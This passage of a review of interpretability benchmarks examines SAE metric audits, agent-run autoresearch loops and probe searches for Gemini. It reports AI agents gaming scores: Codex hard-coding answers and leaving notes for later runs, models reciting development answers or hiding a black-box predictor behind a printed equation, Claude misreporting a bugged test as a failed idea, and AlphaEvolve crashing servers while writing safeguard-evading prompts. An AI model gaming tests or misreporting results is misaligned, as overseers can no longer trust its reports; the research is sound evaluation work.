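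Some of the gain may be luck, because Wang and colleagues used the same steering score to select latents and to report the result. They divided the ranked latents into tiers, measured steering on subsets of them, and kept the best subset for each SAE. The improvement is probably too large and consistent to be mostly chance, but testing the chosen subsets on new instructions would have given a fairer estimate.

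The paper reports that the correlation between interpretability and utility vanished after this selection, with τ at −0.069. However, this figure compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selecting latents, not with the SAE's final steering score. Suppose one SAE improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and another from 0.10 to 0.25. The first still steers better, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 150%. An SAE that steers well from the start has less room for a large percentage gain, so a correlation near zero is compatible with interpretable SAEs still steering better. The result suggests that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but it doesn't establish that interpretability is irrelevant among the selected latents.

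### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

A gain can also fail to appear on a second measure because that measure is faulty. In 2026, Chanin, who had helped create SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations: causal editing, autointerpretability, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The original version of sparse probing used five datasets, and the newer one used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

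In the first part of the audit, Chanin used the five reruns of the same SAE to work out how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be. Both scores are noisy, so the difference has twice the variance of one score. If s is the standard deviation over the reruns, two single runs have to differ by

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. (The factor is 2.78 instead of the familiar 1.96 because s comes from only five runs.) The table gives this threshold along with results from the audit's other two parts. For SCR and TPP, the number after the name is how many latents the test removes.

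| Metric | Smallest reliable difference | Trend as training continues | Correlation with ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.008 | Rises | 0.49 to 0.87 in a synthetic version |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | Rises | Not testable |
| Autointerpretability | 0.016 | Rises | Not testable |
| SCR, 10 | 0.031 | Falls for two of four SAEs | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.086 | Falls | −0.64 |
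| TPP, 10 | 0.039 | Rises | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.039 | Falls | 0.60 |

For TPP with 10 latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the SAE's average score of 0.025. Scoring the same 1,000 latents in every autointerpretability run halved the standard deviation to 0.002, so about half of the small variation between runs came from drawing different latents each time.

For the second part, Chanin trained four SAEs of two designs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction improved steadily, but TPP and SCR both fell in all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more latents. SCR also fell in both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of 10 latents. Anyone who used TPP or SCR at these settings to decide when to stop training would stop too early.

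Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a sign of a bad metric. This assumes that longer training makes an SAE better, which is questionable because training optimizes reconstruction and sparsity. An SAE might reconstruct better while separating concepts less well, as Karvonen and colleagues found with larger dictionaries. Only a test with known answers can show whether the metric is bad or the SAE got worse.

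The third part of the audit supplied one. It used SynthSAEBench, which Chanin had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso to generate artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. Each activation is a weighted sum of the directions that are active at that moment:

x = Σ c_i d_i + b

Here d_i is a direction, c_i is its strength, which is zero most of the time, and b is a constant. Some directions are far more common than others. About two thirds of the directions form trees, in which a direction can be active only if its parent is, just as an animal can be a pig only if it is a mammal. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on such activations. Each SAE had room for only a quarter of the directions, so Chanin assumed that it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones.

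SynthSAEBench has two measures of true quality. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true directions one to one, in whatever way fits best, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. It measures whether the decoder found the right directions. F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times, by combining precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

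If a latent fires 100 times and its direction is active 60 of those times, precision is 0.60. If the direction is active 80 times in total, recall is 60/80 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67.

Sparse probing scores correlated well with MCC, at 0.49 to 0.87 at the standard setting, depending on the type of task. The correlation was close to zero for single directions that were too rare for the SAEs to learn. The correlation with F1 was weaker and in one case slightly negative. A probe's threshold can be fitted separately for each latent, so latents that fire too often don't lower its score. Probing accuracy also neared its maximum too early to separate the SAEs well. On single directions, it was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

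SCR did much worse. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score lower. In the standard setting, SCR correlated well with SAE quality (0.65), but it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin constructed from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On variations of the synthetic data, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though these values are rough because each variation had only five SAEs. These results support Chanin's reading of the fall during training, at least for SCR.

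The evidence on TPP is less consistent. With 500 latents removed, it fell during training on the real model but correlated with MCC at 0.60 on synthetic data. At the standard setting, it rose during training but did not correlate with MCC. Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP. Both dropped to almost zero when Chanin shuffled the decoder, a change that neither sparse probing nor autointerpretability detected. SCR and TPP can therefore help identify a broken SAE, but they may still be unable to rank two working ones.

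Chanin could not check the autointerpretability score against ground truth, because the synthetic directions have no meaning that a language model could describe and the true latents of a real model are unknown. The most widely used measure of whether latents are understandable has therefore passed the tests of noise and training, but it has not been checked against ground truth, which is the most important test.

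Builders usually compare variants of one design, so Chanin also trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, each from three random starts. For 34 scores, this made it possible to calculate

share = V_version / (V_version + V_start + V_time)

where the three terms are the variances between versions, between random starts of the same version, and between points in a training run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark. Four were measures that Chanin groups under reconstruction. The others were two settings of the larger probing suite and causal editing. Autointerpretability reached 0.16, which is weak evidence that it could tell the versions apart. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, each random start produced a different winner.

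The metrics also agreed less with one another when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 on the four very different SAEs and 0.08 on the four similar ones. Two settings of the original sparse probing test had a correlation of −0.4 with each other. Each correlation compares only four SAEs, so single values mean little, but the averages cover many pairs of metrics.

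Part of the drop must be due to noise, which alone can make two measurements of the same quality agree poorly. If noise makes up 70% of the variance in each, their correlation will be about 0.3. So the metrics may still measure related things despite the 0.08. Either way, a small gain on one metric gives a builder almost no reason to expect a gain on another.

The audit also somewhat weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they did best. Their lead in causal editing and sparse probing comes from sounder tests. Chanin did not audit absorption, but a lead of 30% to 40% on that metric is hard to attribute to noise.

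In the audit, the larger probing suite had very little rerun noise, its scores rose throughout training, and it separated the four different SAEs better than any other metric except reconstruction. Chanin credits the number of datasets and more careful probe fitting, both of which other benchmarks could copy. The suite grew out of the study in which SAE probes had failed to beat logistic regression. The audit of similar SAEs used one language model and three random starts, so the shares it reports are imprecise.

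### Discovery, which these tasks leave out

Nearly all of these tasks start with a concept that someone has already named. Wu and colleagues point out that the supervised methods that beat SAEs need to know the concepts in advance, whereas an SAE produces unlabeled candidates. Karvonen and colleagues add that benchmark scores may miss insights that researchers gain from inspecting latents by hand. On this view, losing to a linear probe is weak evidence against SAEs as a way to find new concepts, because researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have already thought of.

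Kantamneni and colleagues found problems in two datasets. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text but disagreed with many of the labels. Many of the disputed sentences turned out to be ungrammatical, and three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of the labels wrong. In a dataset of human and AI writing, the most useful latents fired on punctuation. The researchers then noticed that the AI texts usually ended with a period and the human ones with a space, so a probe could succeed without recognizing AI writing.

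In both cases, logistic regression on the raw activations led to the same conclusion, which Kantamneni and colleagues count against SAEs. But they ran that check after using the latents to find the problem, and confirming a known flaw is easier than finding it. The latent was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences. These results are modest evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery, though they come from only two datasets.

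A fair test would give one group of investigators an SAE and another group simpler tools, without telling either group what there is to find. The auditing benchmark for NLAs came close to this, using AI agents as the investigators, and SAEs did not reliably help them. Even if SAEs had helped, their builders would still not know whether better reconstruction or autointerpretability scores lead to more discoveries, because none of these studies measured that.

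## What happened when AI agents did the optimizing

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, can now run the selection loop without a person. In the usual setup, which researchers call autoresearch, an agent gets a program, a script that scores it, and an instruction to keep any change that raises the score. The agent then repeatedly edits and rescores the program for hours or days.

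An agent can try far more versions than a person would, which gives more chances for a lucky result or for a rare version that exploits a flaw in the score. One search described below tried 2,500 versions. If all the versions are equally good, the highest score among 2,500 is about 3.5 standard deviations of the noise above the average, compared with 1.87 for the highest among 20.

An agent can often read the test, too. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened on a task outside interpretability, in which a program had to identify the Quran verses someone had recited, using an error-filled transcript. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each worked on the task three times. The score was a sum of errors, so lower was better, and a program that did nothing got 2.0. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But Codex had hard-coded 19 to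 41 verse numbers into each of its programs, largely as answers to particular recordings, while Claude Code had hard-coded none.

The researchers then added a held-out set, told both agents about it, and removed the expected answers from the error reports. They also isolated the runs from one another, because agents had been reading earlier runs and leaving notes for future ones. Codex stopped memorizing and lost its lead. The researchers made all four changes at once, so nobody can tell which one mattered. Codex's inflated score had hidden how well its program found and separated the verses, which only the held-out recordings could show. Its error on them was 0.085, against 0.121 for the other agent.

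### Regression models that a language model can read

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop on an interpretability score. Their agents designed regression models, which predict a number from a table of data, such as a house's price from its size and age. These models are much simpler than language models, but the score resembles an autointerpretability score because in both, a language model has to predict behavior from a description.

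Each candidate is a Python class that fits a model to data, makes predictions and prints a text description of the fitted model. To test it, the researchers generate data from a known rule, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with an irrelevant third input x₂. A standard linear method might then print

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

GPT-4o reads only this text and answers questions about the model, such as what it predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The correct answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. Other questions cover which input matters most or which input value would produce a given output. The interpretability score is the share of questions that GPT-4o answers correctly.

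Claude Code and Codex had to raise this score while predicting accurately on 65 datasets. In nine runs they produced 467 working models. The agents optimized against 43 questions, and Singh and colleagues held out another 157. On the held-out questions, HingeEBM, one of Claude's models, scored 0.71. TabPFN, a strong existing black-box model, predicted only slightly better but scored 0.17. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 but predicted much worse than either.

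The agents had instructions not to simply write the answers to the tests, but some models still printed answers to the 43 development questions as part of their own descriptions. These models did well in the optimization loop and much worse on the held-out questions. Most came from Codex at its highest reasoning setting.

Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65 between development and held-out scores, based on 228 models from four runs. They first removed the models whose held-out scores were far below their development scores, which is bound to raise the correlation. In an invented example, four models have development scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and held-out scores of 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, a correlation of 0.99. Adding a fifth model that cheats by reciting answers, with a development score of 1.0 and a held-out score of 0.3, changes the correlation to −0.32. The 0.65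 therefore describes how well the development score works after the cheating models are removed, and identifying those models requires the held-out questions. Someone with only the development scores would probably have picked a cheating model, since such models score so well in development.

The held-out questions were probably a better test than the paper suggests. The paper describes a random split of 200 questions, but its appendix lists 26 or 27 held-out questions in each of six categories and calls them new. A random split would almost never be that even, so the researchers may have written the held-out questions separately. Some held-out types were much harder than their development counterparts. Models passed the development question on irrelevant inputs 87% of the time, but held-out questions on finding the one input with no effect only 7% of the time. Other held-out types, such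 as questions about quadratic functions, were easier.

### Descriptions that leave out part of the model

The held-out questions made it possible to detect the recited answers, but a model can also score well with a description that omits part of how it works. HingeEBM prints a single linear equation. If that equation leaves enough of the data unexplained, a second, more complicated model corrects the predictions, but the description omits this second model. In the paper's example, the true effect of x₂ is 1.5x₂ above zero and 0.3x₂ below it, while the printed slope is 1.54 everywhere. At x₂ = −2, a reader would calculate an effect of −3.1 when the true effect is −0.6. The description also incorrectly calls the model a ridge regression.

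This can raise both scores at once because they use different data. The interpretability questions use small artificial datasets, many of which follow simple rules that the printed equation captures almost completely. The accuracy score uses real datasets, where the hidden part can contribute more to the predictions. New questions of the same kind don't remove that advantage. Eight of the ten models that Singh and colleagues highlight have a display designed separately from the predictor.

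The paper describes two of these, both from Codex, as having a black-box predictor for batches of data and a short equation for display. If such a model also used the equation to answer single queries, it would behave differently in the two tests, much like the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built to recognize fragments of text.

### Other graders and the BLADE benchmark

Singh and colleagues checked whether the results depended on GPT-4o by rescoring 41 models with GPT-5.4 and with Claude Haiku 4.5. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.83 and 0.85, which is good evidence that the results don't reflect a quirk of one grader. The check can't rule out recited answers, because any grader would accept them. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 41 models faced development or held-out questions.

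GPT-5.4 was also a stricter grader. HingeEBM fell to 0.50, and a standard black-box method fell from 0.53 to 0.15, often because GPT-5.4 declined to answer where GPT-4o had guessed without the necessary information in the description. In a new run with GPT-5.4 as the grader, the best models reached 0.71 to 0.73 on held-out questions, compared with 0.69 for linear regression. The best highlighted model had reached 0.80 with GPT-4o, so the choice of grader may account for much of the lead over linear regression.

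The final check used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and a reference analysis by human experts. Four data-analysis agents answered the questions first with standard tools and then with a package of ten evolved models. GPT-4o compared each analysis with the experts' and rated its correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 10.

| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
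|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

Recommending a package doesn't alone explain these gains. When the researchers used the same wording to recommend either of two existing packages, the Copilot agents' scores changed by −2.4% to 3.4%, and Codex's rose by less than 3%. The paper reports that every agent improved on all 13 datasets, but its table shows Copilot with Sonnet falling from 7.9 to 7.7 on one of them.

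BLADE is the paper's strongest evidence that the gains are useful, but it isn't fully independent of the loop. GPT-4o graded both, so the agents may have evolved models whose printed output leads to analyses that GPT-4o scores highly. This is less of a concern for correctness and completeness, which GPT-4o could judge against the experts' analyses, than for clarity. The benefit is easy to understand on the mortgage lending data, where the printed coefficients drew the agents' attention to a small effect of gender. Human ratings of a sample of the analyses would show how much of the remaining benefit reflects GPT-4o's grading bias.

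The held-out questions also seem to have influenced which models went into the package. Singh and colleagues say they chose top-performing models, which they highlight in a chart of accuracy against held-out score. They don't give an exact rule, but choosing from that chart would mean using the held-out questions for selection. A pass rate near 0.7 on 157 questions has a standard error of nearly 0.04. If all 467 models were exactly as readable as linear regression and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.80 by luck, the same as the best of the ten. Many of the models resemble one another, so luck probably contributed less than that, and it can't explain the gap between HingeEBM and TabPFN. Still, the ten models' held-out scores are probably somewhat too high. Two other checks, BLADE and a test of the predictive accuracy of one run's models on 16 new datasets, apparently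 played no part in the selection. In the second check, the accuracy rankings of 41 models on the old and new datasets had a correlation of 0.78.

### Claude's changes to a sparse autoencoder

In March 2026, Chanin, the creator of SynthSAEBench, let Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve SAEs on the benchmark's artificial activations, where the true directions are known (*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, 2026). Claude worked in repeated rounds. In each one, it chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote a report. The best existing design, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 of 0.88. Claude's SAEs reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, matching a logistic regression probe trained on the correct answers. The match between latents and true directions (MCC) rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

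| Change | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| LISTA encoder | Corrects the first guess about which latents are active | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| TERM loss | Gives more weight to activations that the SAE reconstructs badly | Claude, from another paper |
| Decreasing k | Starts training with more active latents than the target | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
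| Detached levels | Stops the middle dictionaries from influencing the smaller ones inside them | An option in the code, with a hint from Chanin |
| Sorting by frequency | Puts the latents that fire most often in the innermost dictionary | Chanin |

The LISTA encoder impressed Chanin most. An ordinary encoder computes a value for every latent at once, so a latent can fire merely because its direction overlaps with that of another concept. LISTA checks how well the first guess reconstructs the activation and uses the error to adjust it. Leaving out the constant terms, the rule is

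h₁ = h₀ + 0.3 W_enc (x − W_dec z₀)

where h₀ holds the encoder's first values and z₀ keeps only the largest of them. Suppose an activation contains only "pig", with strength 1, and the direction for "cow" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The first guess is 1 for "pig" and 0.6 for "cow". Together they overshoot the activation, and the correction lowers "pig" to 0.89 and "cow" to 0.42. The mistaken latent loses a larger share of its value, so it is more likely to drop out when the SAE again keeps only the largest values.

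The SAE explained more variance but matched the true directions less well when it used more than three corrections, or a learned strength instead of 0.3. Claude and Chanin could see this only because they knew the true directions. An agent that optimized reconstruction on a real language model would have preferred the worse versions.

The gains on artificial data have not clearly transferred to real models. The LISTA encoder seemed to break on language models at a strength of 0.3, the setting that worked best on SynthSAEBench. Chanin could not distinguish any effect from noise at a lower strength. The other changes were also inconclusive, because one SAEBench metric would rise while another fell. Chanin thinks sorting by frequency is almost certainly an improvement but has not proved it.

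This outcome is consistent with the benchmark's purpose. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes it as a lower-bound test, meaning that a design that fails on data made to suit SAEs has little hope on a real model. Passing doesn't show that a design will work on one. Everything Claude tried was scored on one artificial model with a fixed set of directions, and Chanin suspects that Claude overfitted its changes to that model. Chanin planned to test the changes on artificial models with different properties, which would show whether this had happened. Another researcher commented under the post that a group of Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same benchmark with a different method, but that method had not been tested on SAEBench.

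No later study appears to have settled whether Claude's changes help on language models. Two months after the post, Chanin's audit explained why the first attempt had been so unclear. It recommended abandoning two metrics, TPP and SCR, which had pointed in different directions in the post. It also found that most SAEBench metrics could not reliably separate variants of the Matryoshka design, such as Claude's SAE.

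*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an SAE task on activations from two real language models. The agents started from a TopK SAE, so the task did not test Claude's design. They had to improve reconstruction at a fixed sparsity while preserving the model's behavior and keeping the latents in use. When the system drafts a task itself, it checks that the search and the final evaluation use separate data. This protects against luck on particular examples, but it does not address the weak link between reconstruction and useful latents.

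Claude's negative results also need checking. In one round, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, and Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. In a long search, a bug like this can lead Claude to reject a good idea without anyone noticing.

### AlphaEvolve and the probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading Gemini's activations. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. The search started from an attention probe, which gives every token a score and a weight and takes the weighted average of the scores. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs in a single large run.

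The selection score improved sharply early in the run. Kramár and colleagues attribute much of this to "climbing randomness", meaning that AlphaEvolve kept some designs because their random seeds happened to score well. They noticed that its designs improved less on the final test than the progress of the run had suggested.

They reduced the problem by training each candidate from several seeds inside the loop. They also recommend tracking metrics that the search doesn't optimize. They usually did a small run, found out why the unoptimized metrics lagged behind, fixed the scoring and then did a larger run. This kind of checking exposed a different fault on a related task, in which AlphaEvolve wrote prompts to get past Gemini's safeguards. It had begun writing prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the score counted a missing response as a success.

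For the final comparison, the researchers trained each design with 100 seeds, chose the best seed on validation data and reported its error on separate test prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the validation data. The table also includes the human-designed probe that they selected for further experiments.

| Probe | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted test error |
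|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, the starting design | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 11.3% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Selected human design | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

AlphaEvolve's design beat its starting point in more than 96% of simulated repetitions of the seed selection, so this part of the gain is probably not luck. It performed about as well as the selected human design. It improved by far the most on attacks in long prompts, but it missed more jailbreaks than the attention probe did.

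The final test was not entirely held out. Kramár and colleagues reserved long-context data for the final evaluation, except for some that they used to give AlphaEvolve feedback during the search. Its biggest gain was therefore on a kind of data that had guided the search. The human designers also knew that long prompts were the main difficulty, so the comparison with them may still be reasonably fair.

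Kramár and colleagues argue that the leak did little harm, because the design also did well on ordinary text-classification datasets with another model, Gemma-2-9B. Its median AUC there was 0.9833, against 0.9834 for the attention probe the search started from. This shows that the search didn't make the design worse for other uses, but not whether the gain on long prompts was inflated. It also suggests that 2,500 attempts produced little improvement outside the problem they targeted.

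The search did find a sound idea. In a very long prompt, a weighted average can dilute a few harmful tokens among a million harmless ones. AlphaEvolve's early design replaced the average with the highest score anywhere in the prompt, nearly the same solution as MultiMax, which people on the team had developed. Later programs contained comments about "Holographic Attention" and other obscure ideas, probably because one instruction asked for something crazy.

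### Comparing the three searches

The held-out tests revealed different problems, partly because they differed from the selection score in different ways.

| Search | Selection score | Main held-out test | What the test revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Accuracy on 65 datasets and 43 questions graded by GPT-4o | 157 other questions | Some models had recited answers, while most still did well |
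| Chanin | F1 and MCC on one artificial model | SAEBench on real language models | The main encoder change seemed to fail at its chosen setting, and the rest was unclear |
| Kramár and colleagues | Weighted validation errors, including some on long prompts | Separate prompts, many of a different kind | The gain was real but smaller than the run had suggested |

Chanin's check differed most from the selection score because it used real activations instead of artificial ones. It was also the least conclusive because the available metrics were so noisy. The new questions in Singh and colleagues' study gave clear results but could not reveal the hidden parts of models such as HingeEBM. None of the three studies held out everything that mattered, and in two of them some held-out information apparently influenced the search or the choice of models.

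One of the Gemini researchers commented under Chanin's post that many reported gains from automated research are probably noise, because AIs can explore far more ideas than people can. The researcher cited a well-known autoresearch run on language model training whose last improvement came from changing the random seed. Chanin agreed that much of the search was probably "hillclimbing noise", but said the search would still be worthwhile if 90% of the results were noise and the rest were insightful.

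This is a good argument for running such searches if someone can afford the tests needed to find the useful 10%. Chanin estimates that properly testing one change to an SAE on language models can easily cost more than $1,000. At that price, testing ten candidates to find one real improvement would cost over $10,000, far more than training a few dozen SAEs on artificial data. The cost is lower when a person can understand why a change should work and test that reason directly. With MultiMax, for example, anyone can check whether averaging makes a probe miss attacks in long prompts. When a higher score is the only evidence for a change, the search has mostly shifted the work from inventing ideas to testing them.

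## Which held-out tests break the loop

A selection score and a reporting score can share test items, a scorer or a definition of quality. Most held-out tests change only one or two of these, so a builder has to choose a test that changes the one that seems most likely to cause an error.

| Test | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | Luck on particular snippets | The scorer's biases, clues in the items, the definition of quality | A little compute |
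| Scorer from another model family | Quirks of one scorer | Mistakes that language models share, clues in the items | A second set of model calls |
| Shuffled explanations | Credit that any description would earn | Descriptions that are accurate but trivial | One more scoring run |
| Explanation-free rules | Credit for known clues in the items | Clues that nobody thought of | Some programming |
| Random-model controls | Credit for structure that training did not create | Errors that occur only in trained models | Many extra SAEs |
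| Synthetic ground truth | The scorer, and any need for a proxy of quality | Differences between artificial and real activations | Building realistic data |
| Human judgment | The language model scorer | The items, and a taste for plausible stories | Skilled people's time |
| Interventions on the model | A definition of quality that covers only when a latent fires | Side effects, and often a language model judge | Many runs of the model |
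| Audits of planted behaviors | The definition of quality, and most of the scorer's influence | Behaviors that may be easier to find than natural ones | Training many models and running many investigations |

New items, shuffled explanations and explanation-free rules take so little compute that a paper has no good reason to omit them. New items alone aren't enough, because any new fuzzing test generated by the same code would have contained the clues Chen found. Synthetic ground truth provides a much stronger test, but Claude's new encoder succeeded on SynthSAEBench and still apparently broke on real language models.

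Shuffling can change how a result should be interpreted. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in the study by Bills and colleagues, and measured how well each description predicted whether its neuron would fire. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. They then trained a probe to combine 16 neurons with similar descriptions, which raised F1 to 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. The probe could learn the concept from almost any neurons, so choosing them by description helped very little.

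### Scoring latents without descriptions

A low autointerpretability score can mean that a latent has no clear meaning or that the explainer described it badly. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, ICLR 2026) removes this ambiguity by leaving out the explainer. Under its definition, a latent is interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, whether or not anyone can put the difference into words.

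In the main test, intruder detection, a judge sees five snippets of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. For example, the four might mention a delayed train, a cancelled flight, a late bus and a missed ferry, while the intruder might come from a soup recipe. The score is the share of trials in which the judge picks the intruder, so guessing gives 20%. In each trial, the four activating snippets have similar activation strengths. The final score averages over ten levels of strength, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

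The researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents of a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time at the highest activation level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs and were mostly lower. This is reassuring, because a judge that relied on patterns people can't see would probably have scored higher than the researchers. A weak judge isn't good enough, however, since the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.52.

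Paulo and Belrose also compared other scores with the human results:

| Score | Needs a written description | Correlation with human intruder detection |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Fuzzing agreed with people about as well as the new tests did, so these results are not evidence that dropping the description makes scores more accurate. Dropping it does leave the builder with no explainer or explainer prompt to tune, which removes several chances to select a result that is good only by luck. Fuzzing's advantage over detection may come partly from its format, since fuzzing and intruder detection both mark tokens and detection doesn't.

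Example embedding replaces the judge with a small model that converts each snippet into a list of numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. For a new snippet q that activates the latent, the method computes

Δ = average similarity of q to activating snippets − average similarity of q to other snippets

If the averages are 0.7 and 0.4, Δ is 0.3, and q is clearly closer to its own group. The score is high if such differences reliably separate the two groups. This takes far less compute than using a large language model, but an off-the-shelf embedding model agreed poorly with people (0.42). Paulo and Belrose therefore fine-tuned it on about 300 latents chosen for scoring above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The method's correlation with fuzzing then rose from 0.50 to 0.87, and its agreement with people rose to 0.78, but a good imitation of fuzzing would have agreed with people about as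 well. A builder who selects by fuzzing and reports example embedding may therefore be reporting nearly the same score they used for selection.

Neither test removes the need for other controls. A latent in a random network that fires only on the word "tasks" would make the intruder very easy to find. The test code also marks random tokens in the intruder and bases their number on the average for the other snippets. A similar procedure gave away the answers in fuzzing, so someone should check how often a rule based only on the marks finds the intruder.

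The inventors of the test supplied the human ratings, which would be a serious weakness if they had rated quality on a scale. But each trial had a right answer that they did not know, so their opinions had little room to influence the result. Ratings of written descriptions don't have this protection. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of GPT-4's neuron descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in a description about pizza and related food items. A sympathetic rater can count it as a success if the neuron fires on pasta, and can excuse the description if it doesn't.

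### Changing the model to test a description

Huang and colleagues also calculated how rarely the original simulation test, with only five random snippets, exposes an overly broad description. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The error becomes visible only if a random snippet contains "2001". If a share p of all snippets do, the chance of this is

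1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

which is 0.5% if one snippet in a thousand mentions 2001. Huang and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fit each description. Neurons fired on only 64% of such texts, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the texts on which the neurons fired. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

These tests only measure when a neuron fires. To check whether the model uses a neuron as its description implies, the researchers copied activations from one prompt to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The prompts determine the correct next word, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

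Swapping a single neuron never changed the answer in this way, so the researchers swapped growing groups of neurons, adding those with the best-scoring descriptions of a concept first. On most tasks, these groups had about the same effect as random groups. Neurons chosen because their activations closely followed the concept had a much larger effect, which shows that swapping could detect useful neurons when the group included them. The exception was numbers, where the neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had more effect than random ones, but still far less than those chosen by their activations.

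Success in such a test is stronger evidence than failure. A model may store the same information in many neurons, so changing one makes no difference. Huang and colleagues also tried only two tasks per concept, and they acknowledge that another task might have given a different result.

For SAE latents, researchers usually turn a latent up and look at what the model writes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave the model neutral openings such as "I think" and generated three sets of texts, one with the described latent turned up and two with random latents turned up. A judge then picked the set that matched the description, a choice that random guessing would get right 33% of the time. For one group of Gemma-2-2B latents, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time using standard descriptions, which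 are based on the texts that activate a latent, and 56.5% of the time using descriptions based on the words a latent promotes.

This study also tests descriptions from Choi and colleagues' system, which writes several for each neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score. These descriptions were better than ordinary ones at predicting which texts activate a neuron (89.8% against 85.6%), but they did worse than descriptions based on promoted words when the test concerned the model's output. Selection therefore gave a real gain on new items of a similar kind but did not close the gap on a different definition of quality. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that Paulo and colleagues had found a negative correlation between several activation-based scores and a score based on interventions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' own test was not fully independent, because GPT-4o mini both wrote most of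 the descriptions and judged the outputs.

AI agents can make the same mistake when they choose latents. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several agents had to find a latent for Portuguese. Claude Opus 5 and three other models chose latents that were active on the right texts, but turning them up produced no Portuguese in any of six test prompts. Another agent's latent, for clinical symptoms, disrupted the output so much that a request for a self-introduction produced a rambling medical history. A builder who counts any change in the output as success would have given that latent a high score.

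In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI that writes separate descriptions of what activates a latent, what the latent promotes, and how the two are connected. They found that the first two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of 215 latents. For example, one latent fires on words about tourism and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The analysis covers only latents for which both descriptions passed DAFI's tests, so the figure may differ for SAE latents in general.

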